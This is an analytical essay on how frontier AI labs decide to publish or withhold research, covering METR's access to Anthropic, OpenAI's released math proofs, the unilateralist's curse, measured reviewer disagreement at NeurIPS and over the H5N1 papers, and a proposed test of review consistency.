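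Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment. It doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It has also disagreed with Anthropic, which is some reason to trust it. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. KSL reports that METR also thought the public version of the August report understated how much Anthropic was accelerating. Only someone with access to the private data could have made that comparison, though it doesn't prove that the redactions were to blame.

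### Mathematics without the method

A lab can keep its methods secret and still publish results that outsiders can check. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step.

A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how OpenAI trained the model. If the proof is in Lean, the reader mainly has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript. OpenAI warned that manuscripts without a formal proof could contain errors, and these need a human referee. Refereeing hundreds of papers would take a long time, but the arguments are available to read.

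Readers can't tell from the proofs how good the model is at mathematics, because that depends on how often it failed. If OpenAI gave it 1,000 problems and published every success, 722 results would be a success rate of 72%. If OpenAI gave it 100,000 problems, the rate would be less than 1%. The proofs also don't show how much computing power the model used or how much mathematicians helped it. Readers have to rely on what OpenAI chooses to disclose about both.

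With GPT-2, OpenAI had published the method but held back the largest model. This time it published the results but withheld both the method and the model. That is much less useful to anyone trying to reproduce the work, though they learn that such results are possible and can study the proofs or train models on them.

Secrecy about the method hinders scrutiny much less here than in METR's assessment of Anthropic. A proof contains the evidence for its conclusion, but most of the best evidence for METR's conclusions was in the material Anthropic removed. Most safety claims are more like METR's, so outsiders can't check them if a lab publishes only the result.

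### What embedded evaluators may see

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and broadly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

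METR can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's prior approval. Anthropic can still redact limited material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture.

These terms are much better for METR than earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. The review came out five days after the announcement, but METR had agreed to the work under the old terms. McCandlish said the November assessment was also separate from the embedded evaluators, so its heavy redactions aren't evidence of how the new terms work.

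It is unclear whether the embedded evaluators may see decisions about research papers. CNA's account doesn't list publication decisions among the things METR can assess. METR could argue that an infohazard review is a safety practice, since its purpose is to prevent publications from causing harm. But access comparable to that of the risk assessment teams would help only if those teams can read the review's records. A commercial decision to withhold a paper would be harder to fit under any of the three headings. Altman's pledge doesn't settle the question for OpenAI either.

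Anthropic could answer it by showing METR a list of withheld papers with the reviewers' reasons. METR could then report how many papers the company had stopped for each reason, without revealing any methods. It could also look for papers with no stated reason.

The table compares a report covered by *SB 53* with an ordinary research paper from a frontier lab.

| | Report required by *SB 53* | Ordinary research paper |
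|---|---|---|
| Ground for removing or withholding material | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or compliance with other laws | Any ground the lab chooses, including reputation |
| Decider | The developer | The lab, often without naming who decides |
| Written reason | Required in the published version, as far as the ground allows | No public reason required; authors may not get one either |
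| Retained original | Unredacted information kept for five years | No retention period under *SB 53* |
| Outside reader | None required, though the EU's code gives its AI Office the full model report | None required |
| Expiry date | None for the redaction | Reportedly six months for DeepMind's "strategic" papers; none for a withheld paper |

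## How consistent these judgments are

No frontier lab appears to have published a log of its prepublication decisions, an audit of them, or even a yearly count of the papers it approved, delayed and refused, so outsiders can't calculate how often two reviewers at the same lab would make the same decision.

There is very little direct evidence about how consistent these judgments are. Alex Hanna said that how a paper was received at Google varied greatly depending on the reviewer, but that is one former employee's impression. METR's check of Anthropic's redactions is the closest thing to a second opinion on a lab's decisions. METR accepted all five redactions in the risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 but disputed the stated reason for two of them. It had seen Anthropic's decisions before forming its own view, which probably made agreement more likely. Five redactions in a risk report are also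 weak evidence about how consistently labs review research papers.

DeepMind's reported decisions appear inconsistent in one case. According to ZDNet Korea's summary of the *Financial Times* story, *제미나이 비판도 금지?"…딥마인드, 논문 발표 제한 논란*, DeepMind said it publishes papers on security flaws after giving the affected company a chance to act, yet it held back one on OpenAI's weaknesses for fear of seeming to retaliate. The papers may have differed in ways nobody has reported.

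### What o1 and R1 can show

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, said OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before answering, and included graphs of scores rising with more training and more thinking time. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training data or the amount of compute. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

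Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, with its weights and a paper on how it was trained. In the paper, DeepSeek named the learning algorithm, described the rewards for correct answers and the stages of training, and discussed two approaches that had failed. It didn't release the training data. Developers who had learned from o1 that the general idea worked could now read how DeepSeek had trained R1 and avoid the two failed approaches.

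The two companies made opposite decisions about the same kind of research, but this is weak evidence that their reviewers would disagree about a given paper. OpenAI had a lead to protect, while DeepSeek was catching up and gained publicity by giving its model away. DeepSeek's paper also revealed less than it would have in September, because every lab already knew that such a model was possible. Reviewers with identical opinions about acceleration risk could have made these opposite decisions. Also, nobody outside OpenAI can check how similar the two companies' methods were.

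If the labs' methods were similar, OpenAI's secrecy kept the general method from other labs for about four months, and perfectly consistent reviewers at OpenAI wouldn't have kept it from them any longer.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose *n* labs hold the same result and each publishes it with probability *p*. If they decide independently, the probability that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

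If five labs each have a 10% chance of releasing a result, there is a 41% chance that at least one releases it. With ten labs, the chance is 65%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider agents who all want only the common good and can each act alone. They show that if each follows its own judgment, someone will act more often than is best for everyone. Whoever acts tends to be the agent who most underestimates the harm. In their opening example, a group of scientists who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV must decide whether to publish.

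The 41% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the labs decide independently. If all five had the same information and used the same criteria, they would all publish or all withhold, and the chance of publication would be 10%. Real labs are probably somewhere in between. Suppose half of all results are tempting enough that each lab independently has a 20% chance of publishing each one, and no lab would ever publish the other half. Each lab would still publish 10% of results overall, but the chance that at least one lab publishes a given result would be 34%.

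Labs also differ in how willing they are to publish. If four labs each have a 2% chance of publishing a result and a fifth has a 90% chance, the result has a 91% chance of getting out. If the four cautious labs never published, that chance would only fall to 90%. Wasil and colleagues similarly argue that even if 90% of the groups building AI are highly safety-conscious, the other 10% may be the most likely to build and deploy powerful models.

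A LessWrong post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, argues that sensible agents would partly escape the problem. Suppose a result is equally likely to be harmful or beneficial, and each of five labs independently judges it correctly 80% of the time. If every lab publishes whatever it judges beneficial, a harmful result has a 67% chance of being published. But a lab's decision only matters if the other four withhold. If they withheld because they all judged the result harmful, the chance that it is beneficial is under 2%, even if the fifth lab judges it beneficial. A lab that reasons this way will be much more reluctant to publish.

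The post adds that agents could do far better by voting. In this example, a majority of the five labs would be wrong only about 6% of the time. A commenter favoured discussion and warned that the whole analysis fails if the agents' errors aren't independent.

I would expect this reasoning to help frontier labs less than it helps the agents in the model.

A lab usually doesn't know whether its rivals have the same result. If they have it and are keeping quiet for commercial reasons, their silence isn't evidence that the result is dangerous. The labs would also have to tell one another what they had found in order to vote on a paper.

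*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another reply, also objects to making agents defer to the group. It points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Someone who publishes over everyone else's objections is sometimes right.

### Why 90% agreement can be poor

Disagreement between reviewers inside one lab is easier to measure, but the overall rate of agreement is misleading. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 papers and each flags ten as too risky to publish as they stand, with five papers in common. They agree on 90 of the 100 papers, but each flagged only half of the papers the other did.

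| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First reviewer clears | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 papers out of 100, which sounds excellent. But 85 of those are papers that worried neither of them, and two people who flagged ten papers each at random would also agree on most of the pile. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance, then

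κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

By chance, both would flag a paper 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would clear it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If each had flagged 50 papers and 45 of them had been the same, they would also have agreed on 90%, but kappa would have been 0.8.

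Half of the papers that one reviewer flagged would have been published unchanged if the other reviewer had read them instead.

### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS has twice measured how often its own reviewers disagree. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as the conference's chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 (26%) of the 166 papers that completed the process. This was close to what the chairs had predicted (25% for Cortes and 20% for Lawrence), but many researchers were surprised that each committee had rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

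The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale and without telling the committees that any paper had a duplicate. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on 35%. The published counts give a kappa of about 0.33 for 2014 and 0.34 for 2021, both lower than in the invented example.

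Many of these disagreements were mild. When the chairs asked senior reviewers about the disputed papers, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline. In another 45%, the reviewer stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% the reviewer thought the other committee had been right. But sometimes one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. A lab's reviewers could likewise disagree if only one of them noticed a useful training trick in an appendix.

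Accepting a paper for a conference is a judgment of merit, so these figures are only loosely relevant to a review for danger. The 2021 experiment also produced a closer comparison, because reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 of the 882 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The committees agreed on 96% of papers, but this was barely better than chance (kappa of about 0.11).

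The volunteers who do the quick screening in Wasil and colleagues' proposal could be just as inconsistent. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to reviewers' uncertainty about what to flag, so a lab with written criteria might do better. A lab's few reviewers can also discuss their judgments with each other more easily than the more than 8,000 at NeurIPS could.

Picking out a few exceptional papers seems harder than picking out the top quarter. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, one chose 29 for talks and other special attention and the other chose 25, with three in common. A lab looking for the handful of papers that could change a rival's plans has a similar task.

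Greater consistency wouldn't necessarily mean better decisions, since a lab that withheld everything would be completely consistent. Cortes and Lawrence note that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. Seven years after the 2014 conference, they found no correlation between the accepted papers' scores and how often other researchers had cited them. They also argue that some variation can be useful, because it stops reviewers from always making the same mistake about the same kind of paper.

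### The reversal over bird flu

A case from biosecurity is much closer to prepublication review. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on how they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets to study how flu spreads in people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). US officials sought advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which had no legal power to stop publication.

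*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that in December 2011 the board voted unanimously to advise the journals to publish the papers only without the details needed to repeat the experiments. At the end of March 2012 it reversed itself, voting unanimously to recommend full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some further clarification.

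NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The authors had revised their papers and presented new data, and the majority now thought the mutations described didn't appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air. New information from the field suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The board also feared that withholding the details would damage international cooperation against flu.

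The board also had a practical reason to change its advice. Redaction was acceptable only if health officials and flu researchers could still get the missing details. Board member Ken Berns says in *One Study, Two Paths* that "they couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and no agency would take on the job. According to CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study*, export control laws would have prevented sharing the redacted data. One member said the board would have preferred to keep its first advice.

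Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a leaked letter that the March meeting had been one-sided. He wrote that the board had heard how useful the data would be for surveillance, but not whether existing surveillance was good enough to use it. When the government accepted the new advice in April, Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, gave the data's value for surveillance and the low risk of direct misuse as reasons for the recommendation, but didn't mention the failure to make redaction work.

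The reversal is therefore poor evidence that the board was inconsistent. The papers and the evidence changed between the two votes, and an option that had seemed available turned out not to be. The split over Fouchier's paper is better evidence, because all eighteen people had the same revised text and briefings. Twelve thought the paper wouldn't enable misuse in the near term, while six called the data "immediately and directly enabling".

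Two of those eighteen members picked at random would have voted the same way only 53% of the time. A panel of five picked at random and decided by majority would have had about an 18% chance of recommending against publication. Wasil and colleagues' example also uses five reviewers. If opinion at a lab were similarly divided, some decisions could depend on who volunteered that week.

A lab should find selective sharing easier than the US government did. Wasil and colleagues describe researchers who discovered a new strain of a lethal nerve toxin, left its genetic sequence out of their paper, and gave the sequence to colleagues who could develop an antitoxin. A lab could likewise share a withheld method with safety groups.

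### How far experts agree about dual-use research

In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) measured disagreement about dual-use research, which people could use for good or harm. They asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to assess up to four projects from a student competition in genetic engineering. One project used insects to deliver protective viruses to crops, and another engineered bacteria to make psilocybin, a psychedelic drug. Eight to eleven experts assessed each project, using questions adapted from US government guidance.

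The experts' ratings varied as much as the students' did. On two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points on the risk scale. The reviewers also said whether they would recommend each of eight precautions, from extra training to stopping the project. Pairs of experts who assessed the same project agreed on about 60% of these recommendations. They agreed more often about stopping or modifying a project (81%), mainly because few of them wanted to do either.

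Part of the problem may be that experts disagree about what counts as dangerous. Experts given the government's definition still estimated that anywhere from 3% to 100% of current synthetic biology research has dual-use potential.

Two of the eight experts who assessed the insect project would have stopped it. If experts in general are split the same way, 24% of randomly chosen five-person panels would include no one who would have stopped it. Those panels might approve the project without anyone making the case against it.

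The study also gives some reason to doubt that a questionnaire would change reviewers' minds. The students rated each project's risk before and after answering the detailed questions, and their ratings did not change significantly. The experts didn't take this before-and-after test, so they might respond differently.

Reviewers probably disagree less in practice than these figures suggest. Greene and colleagues chose projects that were neither obviously safe nor obviously dangerous, and their reviewers worked alone and couldn't question the researchers. The sample of experts was also small. But biologists can at least name the organism and the harm they fear, while a reviewer of the data-ordering paper has to guess how much money it would save a competitor and what the competitor would do with the savings.

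### A test a lab could run

A lab could measure how consistent its reviewers are by giving past papers to new reviewers without telling them the original decision. The new reviewers would work separately, see no authors' names and choose between release, embargo, redaction and withholding. They would also say whether their reason was acceleration, misuse, commercial advantage or reputation. At Anthropic, the difficult cases that go through the infohazard review would be the most useful to include.

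A random sample would contain too few restricted papers to measure precisely how often second reviewers uphold restrictions. If reviewers restrict one paper in ten, a sample of 100 would include about ten restricted papers. If second reviewers upheld half of those decisions, the margin of error would be about 31 percentage points either way, compared with about 14 points for 50 restricted papers. The lab could therefore sample 50 restricted papers and 50 released ones, then weight the results to match the real proportions. If second reviewers restricted 25 of the restricted papers and three of the released ones, raw agreement would be 72%, but weighted agreement would be about 90%, with a kappa of 0.43.

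Hindsight is a serious drawback of using old papers. Anyone who reads a 2024 draft about training reasoning models today knows that DeepSeek published a method in January 2025. The lab should therefore also send a random tenth of its new papers to two reviewers who don't know about each other, as NeurIPS did with its committees.

For new papers, each reviewer would also make two forecasts before deciding. One is the probability that another group will publish an equivalent result within a year if the lab withholds the paper. The other is the probability that a named rival will visibly adopt the method within a year if the lab publishes it. A year later, the lab can score whichever forecast applies using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better.

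Suppose the lab withholds the data-ordering paper. One reviewer gave a 70% chance that someone else would publish the method within a year, and another gave 20%. A university group publishes it in month eight. The first reviewer's squared error is 0.09 and the second's is 0.64, while always answering 50% would give 0.25. One paper is too little evidence to judge the reviewers, but after thirty or forty the lab would know whose forecasts to trust.

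The forecasts would also help explain disagreements between reviewers. If two of them make the same forecasts but reach different decisions, they probably disagree about how much acceleration is acceptable, and the lab's leaders can settle that with a clearer rule. If their forecasts differ, a clearer rule won't help much, and the lab needs better information about its rivals.

The lab can't tell from the later check what would have happened if it had decided differently. If it publishes a paper and a rival adopts the method, the rival might have found the method anyway. Rivals may also use a method without saying so. When two reviewers disagree about a paper, the lab could choose at random between publishing now and waiting six months, as long as neither reviewer thinks immediate release would be dangerous. It could then compare how quickly rivals adopt the methods in each group.

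To test whether concern about reputation influences reviewers, the lab could write two versions of an invented paper comparing its model with a competitor's. The lab's model does worse in one version, and the competitor's does worse in the other. If reviewers delay only the version in which the lab's model does worse, acceleration risk is unlikely to be the reason, because both versions contain the same methods.

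Invented papers would also make it easier to collect enough cases. Wasil and colleagues expected a lab to make three to ten major decisions a year, so collecting 50 real cases would take at least five years. Several labs could send their reviewers the same invented papers and publish the rates of agreement, which would allow the first direct comparison between labs without revealing anyone's methods.
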